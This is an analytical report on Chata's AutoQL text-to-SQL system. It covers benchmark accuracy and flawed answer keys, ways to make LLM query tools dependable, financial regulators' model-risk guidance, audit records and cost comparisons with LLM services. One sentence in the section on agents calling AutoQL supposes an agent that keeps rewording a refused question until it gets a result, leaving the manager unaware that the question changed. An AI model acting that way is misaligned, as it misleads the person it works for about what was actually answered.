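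GPT-5.2 predates the GPT-6 models in Suzuki's experiment, so current agents may do better on BEAVER. Hints about which tables and columns to use roughly doubled GPT-5.2's accuracy. That result supports Chata's practice of working through the database with the customer's expert before anyone asks a question, but it also supports giving an LLM the same information.

The high score on Spider 2.0-Snow calls for some caution. XLANG Lab published the expected answers to every question in December 2024 so that teams could check their work, but teams can also use those answers to tune a system to the test. Still, the leaderboard shows that financial companies are building their own tools. In May 2026, Paytm's system stood at 82.63%, Ant Group's best at 79.89% and Bloomberg's at 70.20%.

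LLMs may also have seen benchmark answers during training. Memon and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 questions from three public datasets without showing it the databases, and it reproduced 48–92% of the gold queries word for word. They therefore wrote the 227 questions in the table's last row about databases published after the model's training data ended. The agent's high score on those questions shows that it can do more than remember answers. Its accuracy also held up on older databases after the researchers renamed every table and column.

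### Wrong answer keys

The answer keys behind these scores contain many errors. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) used an AI agent to flag suspicious entries, and SQL experts made the final decisions. They found errors in 52.8% of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public gold queries. XLANG Lab has updated the Spider 2.0-Snow key since the version they checked.

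Some of the mistakes are basic. One gold query for weather near a point swapped the latitude and longitude. Another, for enrollment in grades 1 through 12, used a column that also counts kindergarten. Jin and Zhu also counted ambiguous questions as errors, which raises their totals.

Researchers corrected 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 open-source systems to measure how much the errors affected the results. CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to first. With only 100 questions, its true accuracy is uncertain by several points, but such a large gain on the same questions shows how misleading the original ranking could be.

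Other audits also found the problem to be serious. The data company Arcwise had already found errors in 32.3% of BIRD Mini-Dev. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (2026), Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues at Google examined apparent failures on BIRD, the original Spider and a third benchmark, and attributed more than two-thirds of these failures to the answer key.

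BIRD's top score is 82%, but if only 47% of the questions are free of errors, a system can reach that score only by matching many of the flawed entries. It may have learned the annotators' habits or seen their answers, and some flawed queries return the right rows anyway. A high score therefore partly measures agreement with the annotators.

Scoring queries by their results can also reward wrong ones. For example, a query for gross revenue returns the same figure as one for revenue net of refunds if the quarter had no refunds. In a pilot training run at Thinking Machines, 32.8% of the queries that matched the reference query's result were not fully equivalent to it.

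Reasonable answers can also differ in form. In *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues note that "a list of customers" could mean their names, their ID numbers or both, yet most scoring programs accept only one version. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that many Spider 2.0 tasks turned out to have several correct answers, so the maintainers repeatedly had to update the scoring.

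A corrected answer key gives a better estimate of what current systems can do. Thinking Machines worked with some of the same researchers as Jin and Zhu to train ReViSQL-K2.6, a version of the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6, on questions that experts had checked. It scored 91.37% with one attempt per question. With 16 attempts and a vote among the results, it scored 92.97%, 0.01 points above the human score. That difference is meaningless, since one question out of 498 is worth 0.2 points and the people took the original test. But the score suggests that AI can now match skilled people on questions of this kind when the relevant business facts come with the question.

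None of these scores is for AutoQL. Neither Chata nor AutoQL appears on XLANG Lab's leaderboard from May 2026, and Chata hasn't published a BIRD score. Chata could fairly object that these benchmarks test systems on unfamiliar databases, while it builds a model for each one. But BIRD's development set covers only 11 databases, so Chata could build a model for each and have someone else score them against a corrected answer key. That would give buyers their first direct comparison.

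### Making an LLM system more dependable

Companies that use LLMs for this work rarely rely on the model alone. These are the main additions, with the property from the previous section that each one improves most:

| Addition | Main improvement | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic layer | Correctness and paraphrase stability | Someone has to write and maintain the definitions |
| Approved queries, run unchanged | Correctness and determinism | They cover only the questions on the list |
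| Checks before an answer goes out | Correctness | Rejected queries reduce coverage |
| Voting among several queries | Determinism | A common mistake can win the vote |
| Saved queries from past questions | Determinism | Saved mistakes also repeat |

A semantic layer is a maintained list of business definitions that sits between users and the database. For the firm whose manager asked about revenue from Acme, part of it might look like this:

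```
metric:       net revenue
also called:  revenue, sales, turnover
calculation:  SUM(invoiced) - SUM(refunded)
quarter:      fiscal; year starts February 1
customer:     whole group, with subsidiaries
```

These five lines would reduce the question's eight possible readings to one. The LLM would also calculate "Acme sales" and "Acme revenue" the same way, provided it used the definitions correctly.

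Activant Capital cites a 2023 study by the software company data.world in which ChatGPT answered 16% of questions correctly from a complex company database, and 54% when given a map of business terms and their relationships. Today's models are much better, so the size of the gain is out of date, but a current LLM still needs someone to supply a firm's fiscal year. *GROUND* (2026) points out that the standard benchmarks don't directly test whether a system uses approved metrics, required filters and access rules, all of which matter to a bank.

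Snowflake built Cortex Analyst around a semantic layer. In a description from the time of GPT-4o, Snowflake claimed that the product was more than 90% accurate on real business questions in internal tests, almost twice as accurate as an LLM writing SQL in a single attempt. Cortex Analyst also rejects ambiguous questions and suggests similar ones that it can answer, much as Chata says AutoQL does.

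Customers can give Cortex Analyst "verified queries" that their own analysts have checked. When a new question resembles one of them, the system shows the verified query to the LLM as an example. The LLM still writes a new query, which can contain mistakes or vary. Running the verified query unchanged would avoid this.

Automatic checks differ in the mistakes they can catch. Snowflake finds errors with its SQL compiler and sends them to an LLM to correct. Salesforce, the business software company, first has the database generate a plan for running each query, without retrieving the results. Such a check would have flagged less than 1% of the queries in the financial test above, because nearly all of them ran.

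Alrashed and colleagues developed two ways to check a query's meaning:

- The system translates the SQL back into English and has a separate LLM compare it with the question. For the Acme query that returned $180,000, the translation might read "gross invoices to Acme Group from January to March", which would reveal the wrong quarter if the checker had the firm's calendar.
- The system makes up a tiny database, works out the answer from the question and tests whether the query returns it. One invoice with a refund would be enough to distinguish gross from net revenue.

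Their methods flagged 64% of a leading system's errors. The other 36% would still have reached the user, so the checks reduce the need for human review but don't remove it.

Salesforce's *How We Built a Text-To-SQL AI Agent to Get Instant Answers* describes Horizon Agent, an internal tool that answers employees' questions in the messaging program Slack. At launch, it was right only about half the time. The team can now correct a gap in the tool's business knowledge in about 15 minutes, including automatic tests for new mistakes. The team also made the tool explain its SQL and ask clarifying questions where it previously refused to answer. Salesforce doesn't say how accurate the tool is now, so the effect of these changes is unknown.

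Inconsistent answers were another problem. Salesforce says an LLM asked the same question ten times might be right only eight times. Horizon Agent therefore writes ten queries, discards the outliers and picks the most representative of the rest. If each query independently had an 80% chance of being right, at least six of the ten would be right about 97% of the time. But if the model misunderstood a term and each query had an 80% chance of making the same mistake, at least six would share that mistake just as often, and Horizon Agent would tend to pick one of them.

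Saving past queries also reduces variation, but it can return outdated answers. If the system saves the answer, a manager who asks for "total fees" after a new trade will get the old total. If it saves the SQL with fixed dates, a question about "last month" first asked in April will still return March's fees in May. A better design would save the query with placeholders for dates and retrieve the data again each time. It would also match questions strictly, since "fees by client" and "fees by region" are similar phrases with different answers.

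### Competing designs that use fixed rules

Several other systems limit how much of the query a language model writes. LuthorSQL is the closest published counterpart to AutoQL. It uses a model with 7 billion parameters that reads the database description and question once, then fills in a form specifying the columns, calculations, filters and groupings. An ordinary program turns the form into SQL and works out the joins. The model can only take filter values from the question, the hint that comes with it or the database, so it can't make up a customer's name.

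The system prepares up to 32 versions of the query, runs them and uses a second trained component to choose one. It scored 68.03% on BIRD's hidden test questions. That is well below the leaders, but the model is small and hadn't been trained on the test databases. The form's rigid structure also prevents it from expressing about 15% of the reference queries in BIRD's development set.

A fixed program doesn't guarantee a repeatable answer either. LuthorSQL drops any query that takes longer than three seconds to run, unless no other query returns usable data. When the system is busy, the best query might miss the limit and a worse one could replace it. AutoQL may not work this way, but it could, which is another reason to test it at busy hours.

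*CoeusBI*, by Lian, Li and colleagues, describes a system at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, that divides the work in a comparable way, with an LLM writing a simplified form of the query and a deterministic program converting it to SQL. Another agent prepares combined tables in advance so that most questions need no joins. Thousands of Baidu employees use the system every day, so the approach works at a scale that Chata hasn't publicly shown.

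Quarrio's offer sounds much like Chata's. Intellyx's *Quarrio* (2026), a short analyst brief, describes models that run on ordinary processors and give "deterministic" answers to plain-language questions. Quarrio's software can also ask for clarification or reply "I don't know". The brief includes no accuracy tests, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between the two companies.

### An LLM agent that calls AutoQL

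An LLM agent that calls AutoQL, as Chata proposes, doesn't have to write SQL or explore the database, and it benefits from the definitions Chata collected during setup. But AutoQL's consistency applies only to the step it performs.

Suppose the manager at the wealth management firm asks an agent the same question on Monday and Tuesday of one week in April, and no one changes the data:

| Step | Monday | Tuesday |
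|---|---|---|
| Manager asks the agent | Which region did best last month? | Which region did best last month? |
| Agent asks AutoQL | total fees by region last month | average fee by region last month |
| AutoQL returns | East 225, West 80 | East 75, West 80 |
| Agent replies | East did best | West did best |

The East had three trades in March and the West had one, so the East leads on total fees and the West on the average fee. Both sets of figures are correct, but the manager gets opposite answers because the agent used a different meaning of "best" each day. This would happen even if AutoQL gave the same answer to each of the agent's questions 300 times out of 300.

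If the agent asked for the total 90% of the time and the average 10% of the time, two runs would agree only 82% of the time:

```
(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82
```

Making AutoQL more consistent could not raise that number.

The last step can vary too. The agent might write one day that the East earned nearly three times as much as the West and another day that it brought in 74% of the fees, and both statements would be consistent. But it could also compare the East's 225 in March with the whole firm's 95 in February and wrongly report growth.

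Refusals create another risk. When AutoQL refuses a vague question, a person would probably think again about what to ask. An agent set up to complete its task might keep rewording the question until AutoQL returned a result, and the manager might never learn that the final question differed from hers.

Memon and colleagues tried the opposite order, sending the user's own words to the small model first and calling the LLM agent only when that model's best two answers had similar scores. About half the questions never reached the LLM. On 348 held-out BIRD questions, accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of the agent's alone. In one comparison on the 227 newer questions, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.3%, while in another the two systems did equally well. A Chata customer could set up something similar by sending each question directly to AutoQL and calling an agent only after a refusal.

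Customers who prefer to send questions to the agent first can still limit the variation. For a recurring report, they can fix the questions that go to AutoQL and have an ordinary program copy the figures into the text. For other questions, the agent's reply can show the wording it sent to AutoQL alongside the "Interpreted As" line, so the manager would see "average fee" before relying on the answer. The repeatability test should also cover the whole system, by sending the manager's question to the agent 300 times and comparing the final replies.

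## What financial rules require of an AI-produced figure

Chata's supporters argue that regulation gives financial firms a reason to buy AutoQL. Augustsson said the most demanding institutions require an audit trail, and Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov think compliance was central to both investors' decisions. They write that with AutoQL, "Compliance teams can reproduce any output on demand," which they attribute to its deterministic design.

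Regulators want financial firms to document, test and monitor their AI systems. But a system doesn't have to give the same answer every time under Canada's guideline on models, the US banking agencies' joint guidance or the US brokerage regulator's advice on generative AI.

### Canada's guideline on models

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's banks. Its *Guideline E-23* deals with model risk, the risk of harm from flaws in a model or from the way people use it. The guideline takes effect on May 1, 2027, and covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, trust companies and the Canadian branches of foreign banks.

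AutoQL almost certainly counts as a model under the new guideline, which defines models to include AI that "processes input data to generate results". The previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, according to *New guidance for AI models*, a summary by the law firm DWW. A program that translates questions into SQL might not have met that definition.

The amount of work depends on the risk. Each institution rates its own models and can exempt those with negligible risk from most of the requirements. A bank that used AutoQL only to look up branch opening hours could probably exempt it, but one that used it for regulatory returns could not. For models that aren't exempt, OSFI expects institutions to do the following:

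- Document the model's methods, assumptions and limitations, and the part that experts' judgment played in building it.
- Know where the development data came from, and control the quality of any synthetic data. Chata's generated pairs of questions and queries are synthetic, so a bank would need to learn how Chata checks them.
- Have people independent of the developers review the model, both when it is new and after changes to its algorithms, parameters or data definitions. Retraining AutoQL would presumably call for a review, though a small change might need only a short one.
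- Monitor the model in use, including its performance, its input data and any version updates, and decide in advance what would count as a failure.
- Keep a record of the model's version, deployment date, data sources, approved uses and limitations.

These expectations also apply to models that a bank buys. A Canadian bank therefore couldn't leave the review to Chata, and would need enough information from the company to do its own.

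In the guideline, OSFI uses the word "repeatable" to describe an institution's practices in developing models. It doesn't ask for repeatable outputs. OSFI's *Backgrounder* says the guideline doesn't prohibit any particular modeling approach, so a bank may use an LLM whose answers sometimes vary if the bank manages the risk.

### The US banking agencies' guidance

In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the model risk guidance that banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is advisory and mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

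The agencies define a model more narrowly than OSFI does. Their guidance describes a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and "deterministic rule-based processes" that are not based on such theories. They also exclude generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, but include other kinds of AI.

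Chata's "deterministic AI" probably doesn't qualify for the guidance's exclusion of deterministic processes. The exclusion is for rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, and Vertica describes AutoQL's models as deep learning, which is a statistical method. AutoQL might fall outside the guidance for other reasons. It writes new SQL, which is arguably generative, and a total from a database isn't an estimate in the usual sense. The finished query is easier to classify, since adding up a column is simple arithmetic whether AutoQL, an LLM or an analyst wrote the SQL.

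Even if AutoQL fell outside the guidance, the agencies would still expect banks to manage its risks with suitable controls. Their advice on models bought from vendors also makes sense for AutoQL, however it is classified. They acknowledge that a vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret, but still advise banks to understand the product's design, development data and performance, and to check that it remains accurate.

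More specific US guidance on AI has begun to appear. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the April guidance, said the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI. That request was still only planned on July 9, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Later in the year, the OCC (2026) published a framework that examiners can use to evaluate banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. It has sections on model risk, vendors, testing, and documentation and auditability.

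State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group had also published questions that examiners may ask about AI and documents they may request. A US bank that buys AutoQL should therefore be ready to answer questions about it, even if the April guidance doesn't apply.

### FINRA's advice to brokers

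The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, writes and enforces rules for US brokers. Its 2026 oversight report, published on December 9, 2025, discusses generative AI at much greater length than the previous year's report, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

FINRA's *GenAI* reminds brokers that the existing rules on supervision, communications and recordkeeping apply whatever technology they use. It then suggests ways to monitor generative AI that firms "may want to consider", such as storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version they used and when, and having people check the outputs for errors. These suggestions don't create new obligations, but they do show what FINRA thinks a careful firm would record.

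FINRA also defines hallucination more broadly than Chata's supporters do, to include any inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. The wrong figure of $180,000 for Acme's revenue could therefore count as a hallucination, even though it came from real invoices. A broker using a product sold as free of hallucinations may still encounter the errors that concern FINRA.

Debevoise also advises brokers not to overstate what their AI can do, because other regulators have brought charges over exaggerated claims about AI, known as "AI washing". A broker would be wise to test Chata's "100% consistent" claim before repeating it to clients.

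Agents make recordkeeping harder. FINRA warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make its results hard to trace. When an agent calls AutoQL, AutoQL receives only the agent's question, so the firm would also need to store the user's original words and the agent's final reply.

### Repeating, tracing and justifying a figure

People who call a system "auditable" may mean any of three things. An examiner who wanted to check a figure could ask about each of them separately:

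| Demand | Examiner's question | Evidence the firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the result | Can you produce this figure again? | The query and the data as it was at the time |
| Trace the result | Which records and calculations produced it? | The query, the business definitions and the underlying records |
| Justify the method | Why do you trust the system that wrote the query? | Documentation, test results and an independent review |

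Determinism helps most with repeating a result. If a firm has kept all the inputs, a deterministic system will write the same query again, and the database will return the same figure.

Determinism does little to make a figure traceable. If a deterministic program displayed only the number 225, an examiner could not see how it was calculated. Even an LLM that wrote a different query every time would be traceable if it logged each one. Logging is a separate feature that any vendor can build, although Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov call traceability and "compliance-grade logging" consequences of Chata's architecture, "not add-ons". An LLM that writes queries can also provide the readable SQL that makes AutoQL's figures traceable.

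Determinism makes a method easier to test, but it doesn't justify the method, since a system can be consistently wrong. A reviewer who asks a deterministic system 300 questions once knows how that model version will answer those exact questions on the same data. If the answers vary, she has to ask each question several times and can only estimate how often the system is right. Ten runs of each question would mean checking up to 3,000 answers.

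OSFI and the US banking agencies devote most of their guidance to how banks should justify their models through documentation, testing, independent review and monitoring. Determinism can make some of that work cheaper, but a bank would still have to do it.

### What to keep for a year

A firm that may have to reproduce a figure a year later should keep five things. This list is based on the inputs that determine an answer and the SQL that connects them to the figure, not on any one regulator's rules.

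| Record | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| The question, with its date and time, the user's permissions and any locked filters | The same words can mean different dates or rows |
| The generated SQL | It specifies the exact calculation |
| The model version | A retrained model may write different SQL |
| The business definitions | They show what a word such as "fees" meant at the time |
| A snapshot of the data | Later corrections can change the result |

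The SQL and the snapshot are usually enough to reproduce the number, with two common exceptions. If the SQL refers to "today" instead of a fixed date, a query for last month's fees will select a different month next year. Some databases also hide rows from users according to their permissions, with no sign of it in the query, so an examiner with wider access could run the same SQL and get a larger total.

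The other records show how the software turned the question into that SQL. For AutoQL, they should include the customer names and other labels it uses to interpret questions. Chata refreshes these labels on a schedule, as it explains in *Architecture*, so they may have changed since the user asked.

### A figure that changed after the report

The invented wealth management firm shows why the snapshot matters. On April 15, 2026, its manager asks for "total fees by region last month" and gets 225 for the East. She puts that figure in a report to the firm's regulator.

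On May 6, a clerk notices that someone reversed the digits in trade 104's fee and changes it from 45 to 54. In October, the firm adds a table of refunds to the database, and Chata retrains the model to subtract refunds from fees. The East had refunds of 20 on its March 2026 trades.

In April 2027, an examiner asks where the 225 came from. The firm could try to reproduce it in several ways:

| What the firm runs in April 2027 | Figure for the East |
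|---|---|
| The original question, word for word | Fees for March 2027, less refunds |
| The question with "in March 2026" instead of "last month" | 214 |
| The original SQL on the current data | 234 |
| The original SQL on the data from April 15, 2026 | 225 |

AutoQL could be fully deterministic and still produce all four results, because the clock, the model or the data differs each time. Only the last attempt reproduces the report. Comparing it with the third shows that the later correction to trade 104 explains the difference of 9. The firm can then decide whether it needs to correct its report.

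Without the snapshot, the firm would have the right query, but running it would give a different total from the one in the report. It couldn't prove that a correction caused the difference, and the examiner might wonder whether someone had deleted a trade or typed the wrong number into the report.

Keeping a full copy of a large database for every report would be expensive. The firm can instead keep the old version of each row whenever someone changes it:

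| trade_id | fee | recorded_from | recorded_until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 45 | 2026-03-19 | 2026-05-06 |
| 104 | 54 | 2026-05-06 | |

To see the data as it was on April 15, an analyst adds a condition that selects the row in force on that date. This works only if every table in the query keeps its past rows and is filtered by the same date. If the Cole Family, the client in trade 104, had since moved from the East to the West, and the clients table kept only current regions, the old fee would appear under the West instead of the East.

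AutoQL can't preserve this history by itself because its read-only connection prevents it from adding old versions of rows to the customer's tables. Other vendors' products have the same limitation. ThoughtSpot, which sells AI software for business data, warns that its software fetches results again when a user reopens a saved chat, so they may no longer match the original data.

### What AutoQL records

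Administrators can retrieve AutoQL's log of questions and queries through the API, according to Chata's *FAQs*. They can also link entries from one session, which would help an examiner follow a chain of questions. The table compares the public documentation with the list of records above.

| Record | What the documentation describes |
|---|---|
| Question and user ID | In AutoQL's log |
| Date and time | Not listed, but Vertica's database log includes the start time |
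| Permissions and locked filters | Not listed, though the SQL may show some of them |
| Generated SQL | In AutoQL's log and in Vertica's |
| Model version | Not listed as part of the log; Chata tracks versions internally |
| Business definitions | Not listed |
| Snapshot of the data | Not provided |

This log gives an examiner a good start on tracing a figure, because it connects the user's words to the SQL. But it doesn't support the analysts' broader claim that compliance teams can reproduce any output on demand. In the example above, the firm could rerun the original SQL from the log, but it would get 234 unless it had kept its own record of the old data.

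AutoQL may record more than Chata has documented, and its log probably includes a time stamp, since that is a basic part of a log. A buyer can check by asking for a sample entry, and should also ask how long Chata keeps the log. The *Intro to the Integrator Portal*, a guide to the website where customers manage AutoQL, mentions history logs but gives no retention period.

Customers can fill some of the gaps themselves. Chata's API has commands for listing and installing models, according to its *Introduction*, so a customer could keep a dated record of which model it was using. The customer could also save the definitions it agreed with Chata during setup and record each later change.

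Vertica reported in 2022 that Chata deployed platform changes to customers' installations "dynamically" when needed. If Chata still does this, a bank subject to Guideline E-23 would need advance notice of any change that could affect answers, so it could review the change first. Vertica also describes a sandbox, a separate test area where a customer can try a model before giving users access to it.

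### Replaying a query that an LLM wrote

A system built on an LLM can reproduce an old figure in the same way. If the firm in the example had used an LLM to write the SQL and saved the query, it could have rerun that query on the data from April 15 and got 225. It wouldn't have needed to ask the LLM again and risk getting a different query.

Some vendors already keep the necessary records. The data management company Collibra sells a tool that uses generative AI to write SQL, and its *Generative AI Audit Trail* describes a log of who used the tool and when, what they typed and which query it suggested. For askEdgi, another AI data tool, OvalEdge's *Audit and Traceability Overview* lists a field for the model version and describes protection against tampering. Chata's public documentation mentions neither for AutoQL's log. Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov write that most general-purpose LLM tools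 cannot satisfactorily explain how they computed a number. This criticism is fair for a chatbot that writes figures directly, but not for a tool that saves its SQL.

Chata can reply that replaying a logged query doesn't guarantee that an LLM will write the same query next time. Suppose the manager asks for last month's fees in April and again in May. In April, the LLM might select trades by the date they were made, and in May by the date the client paid. The firm could reproduce both figures exactly, but it couldn't properly compare them, and someone would have to compare the two logged queries to notice the problem. A deterministic system would normally use the same calculation both times if Chata hadn't retrained the model in between.

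Approved queries solve this problem for a monthly report, but not for hundreds of employees who each ask their own questions. If two advisers with the same permissions type the same question about a client on the same day, a deterministic system will give them the same figure. None of the guidance discussed here requires this consistency, but it would save a firm from explaining why two advisers got different figures.

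A deterministic system also lets an auditor check the log itself. The auditor could rerun the original question on the same version of the model, with the same date and settings, and compare the resulting SQL with the SQL in the log. A mismatch would mean that the log is incomplete or that someone altered it. With an LLM whose queries vary, a mismatch could just be normal variation.

This check is possible only if the old model still exists. OSFI advises institutions to keep retired models for a set period as a benchmark or fallback, but a bank that uses a commercial LLM depends on the provider, which may withdraw the model within the year. Chata could improve on this by promising to keep every version of a customer's model for as long as the customer has to keep its reports. Chata doesn't promise this in its public documentation, so a bank would need to negotiate it in its contract.

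## What running on ordinary processors saves

Chata also claims that AutoQL costs far less to run than generative AI. The claim in the Numeum listing is "up to 99.8% lower cost than GenAI tools". Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov put production costs at roughly 0.2% of those of a comparable generative AI deployment, but warn that the figure comes from Chata and that no one has independently verified it. The two figures match, since a 99.8% saving leaves 0.2%, although "up to" describes the best case and "roughly" a typical one.

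Neither source names the generative system in the comparison or gives the number of questions. They also don't specify whether "cost" means what Chata spends on computing or what the customer pays. In its summary of an interview with Cherniwchan, Info-Tech says only that Chata's choice of processor "may lower computational costs".

### Why a small model is cheap to run

Chata attributes the saving to running its models on CPUs, the general-purpose chips in ordinary servers. A CPU has perhaps a few dozen cores, which can switch quickly between different tasks. A GPU has thousands of simpler units that do the same calculation on many numbers at once, and its memory supplies those numbers much faster. Language models mostly multiply and add, so GPUs suit them well, but GPU servers are expensive to buy or rent.

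The work a model does depends mainly on its size. As a rule of thumb, it performs two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, one multiplication and one addition:

```
operations = 2 × parameters × tokens
```

Suppose AutoQL's main model, whose real size is unknown, has 200 million parameters and a competing LLM has 100 billion:

| | Small model | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 million | 100 billion |
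| Operations per token | 400 million | 200 billion |
| Operations to write a 40-token query | 16 billion | 8 trillion |
| Memory, at two bytes per parameter | 0.4 GB | 200 GB |

At these sizes, the small model does 0.2% as much computation as the LLM, so the size difference alone could account for Chata's figure. The last row shows why large models need GPUs. A model must read its parameters from memory to write each token. On a CPU server that reads 400 GB a second, the 40-token query would take the LLM at least 20 seconds and the small model about 0.04 seconds.

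The rule counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, and many LLMs use only a fraction of their total. Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman experiment, uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion. The small model would do about 0.9% as much work per token as Qwen.

AutoQL's narrow scope also saves work by shortening the input. Its model learned the customer's schema in training, so it needs little input besides the question, while an LLM also needs a description of the tables each time. If the small model handles 60 tokens per question and the 100-billion-parameter LLM handles 4,500, the LLM does 37,500 times as much work instead of 500 times. The cost difference is smaller, because a busy GPU performs each operation more cheaply than a CPU and can serve many users at once.

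None of this saving comes from determinism. The small model would do almost the same computation if it sampled its tokens at random. Making an LLM deterministic usually slows it down, as Gond and colleagues found with SGLang.

Running AI on CPUs isn't unique to Chata. Lenovo Press' *The Business Value of CPU-Based Inference* promotes Lenovo's CPU servers for running LLMs, though it says GPUs remain essential for the most demanding work. The consultancy Analysys Mason (2026) suggests that companies run open models on their own CPUs or GPUs to control costs, but warns that this may be slow. A competitor with an equally small model could therefore match Chata's computing costs, even if its answers weren't repeatable.

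### What the customer pays

Chata's customers pay its prices, which may have little to do with its computing costs. The prices in Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov's note start at US$15,000, plus US$0.05 per "outcome". If 500 users each ask ten questions on each of 20 working days, and every question counts as one outcome, the monthly usage charge is:

```
500 × 10 × 20   = 100,000 questions
100,000 × $0.05 = $5,000
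```

The $15,000 adds another $1,250 a month if the customer spreads it over a year. The note doesn't specify whether the charge is one-time or annual.

Chata's sources also disagree on what the five cents buys. The TELUS listing starts at $0.05 per "trained model query", requires a one-year commitment and mentions a possible implementation fee. Chata's *FAQs* describe a price per API call, meaning each request that a program sends to AutoQL. The definition affects the bill in several ways:

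- If refusals are free and 87–95% of questions return data, the usage charge falls to $4,350–4,750.
- If refusals count and users reword each refused question once, it rises to $5,250–5,650.
- If automatic checks count, an alert that runs every hour costs $36 over a 30-day month. One such alert for each of the 500 users would cost $18,000, more than three times as much as their questions.

Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov argue that by using CPUs, Chata "sidesteps" costs that spike as usage grows. That may be true of Chata's own costs, but at the published price a customer's bill grows in proportion to use. The $5,000 bill for 500 users would become $20,000 for 2,000 users unless Chata offers a volume discount. The analysts sensibly advise buyers to ask any vendor what it would charge for questions from 500 users and from 2,000.

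By a rough estimate, Chata's computing costs could be far below its price. Suppose a CPU server costs $0.40 an hour and AutoQL needs half a second per question. The month's 100,000 questions would take about 14 hours and cost less than $6. Keeping the server on all month for a single customer would cost about $290. Either amount is a small part of $5,000, and the rest has to cover Chata's staff, support, sales and any profit. Low computing costs therefore benefit Chata first, and customers gain only if Chata lowers its prices.

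Customers that host AutoQL themselves benefit more directly, because they pay for the servers. In the installation Vertica described, the customer supplied and ran a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that share the work of running software. But the TELUS listing's five-cent price is for this self-hosted version, so these customers pay for queries as well as servers.

### The same month with an LLM

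LLM providers usually charge by the token. OpenAI calculates the cost of a request with this formula, here slightly rearranged:

```
cost = (input tokens  × input price
      + cached tokens × cached price
      + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000
```

The prices are per million tokens. Cached tokens are text that the service has recently processed and can reuse at a discount.

The comparison uses assumed token counts for two designs. In the simpler design, the LLM makes a single call, reading 4,000 tokens (the question, table descriptions and business definitions) and writing 500, including any reasoning. The second design is an agent that makes six calls, one for each step in the earlier example about fees by region. It starts with the same 4,000 tokens and rereads the whole session at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads 39,000 tokens in total and writes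 3,000. The initial comparison assumes that neither design uses cached tokens.

OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Sol, its mid-priced model in September 2026, was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The cost per question is therefore:

```
One call:  (4,000 × $2 + 500 × $10) / 1,000,000    = $0.013
Agent:     (39,000 × $2 + 3,000 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.108
```

The table shows such costs for 100,000 questions and includes the cheaper GPT-6 Luna and two other services. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 and $40 per million tokens. Google Cloud's *Data Cloud Agent pricing and free trial* lists $3 and $20 for a group of agents that includes Conversational Analytics, the product here most like AutoQL.

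| System | Input / output price | One call | Agent with six calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $65 | $540 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1,300 | $10,800 |
| Google's data agents | $3 / $20 | $2,200 | $17,700 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $5,200 | $43,200 |

AutoQL's $5,000 is less than half the cost of the agent using GPT-6 Sol, but nearly four times the cost of a single call to the same model. The agent using GPT-6 Luna costs about a tenth as much as AutoQL, though a cheaper model may make more mistakes.

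The 99.8% claim can't be true of the customer's bill in any of these cases. If $5,000 were 0.2% of the cost of an LLM system, that system would cost $2.5 million a month, or $25 per question. Even the agent using Claude Fable 5.2 costs only about 43 cents per question.

The claim is more plausible for computing costs. The $6 of server time in the earlier estimate is about 0.05% of the $10,800 for GPT-6 Sol's agent. But a server kept running all month for one customer costs $290, which is 2.7% of the same bill and more than half of GPT-6 Luna's $540. The saving therefore depends on how busy Chata's servers are and which LLM it chose for comparison. These comparisons also exaggerate the saving, because the LLM figures are retail prices that include the provider's other costs and any profit, while Chata's figures cover only the server.

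Caching would cut the agent's monthly bill from $10,800 to $5,850, close to AutoQL's. Of the 39,000 tokens that the agent reads, 30,000 repeat earlier steps. With GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI charges $0.20 per million tokens to reuse such text and $2.50 per million to store new text for reuse.

Long reasoning can make an answer more expensive. OpenAI notes that requesting more reasoning effort doesn't change the price per token but can change how many tokens a model uses. After a 4,000-token prompt, five cents pays for 4,200 tokens of output from GPT-6 Sol, and a model that reasons at length could use more than that on a difficult question. Analysys Mason warns of "bill shock" from agents that start other agents or run code that uses paid services. Chata's fixed price per question protects customers from this risk if the contract clearly defines an outcome.

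A customer can replace the token assumptions with measurements from its own questions. For example, the *Inference Benchmarking Suite*, a developer's public project, runs the same 25 text-to-SQL questions on 15 LLMs and records each model's accuracy, speed, tokens and cost per query.

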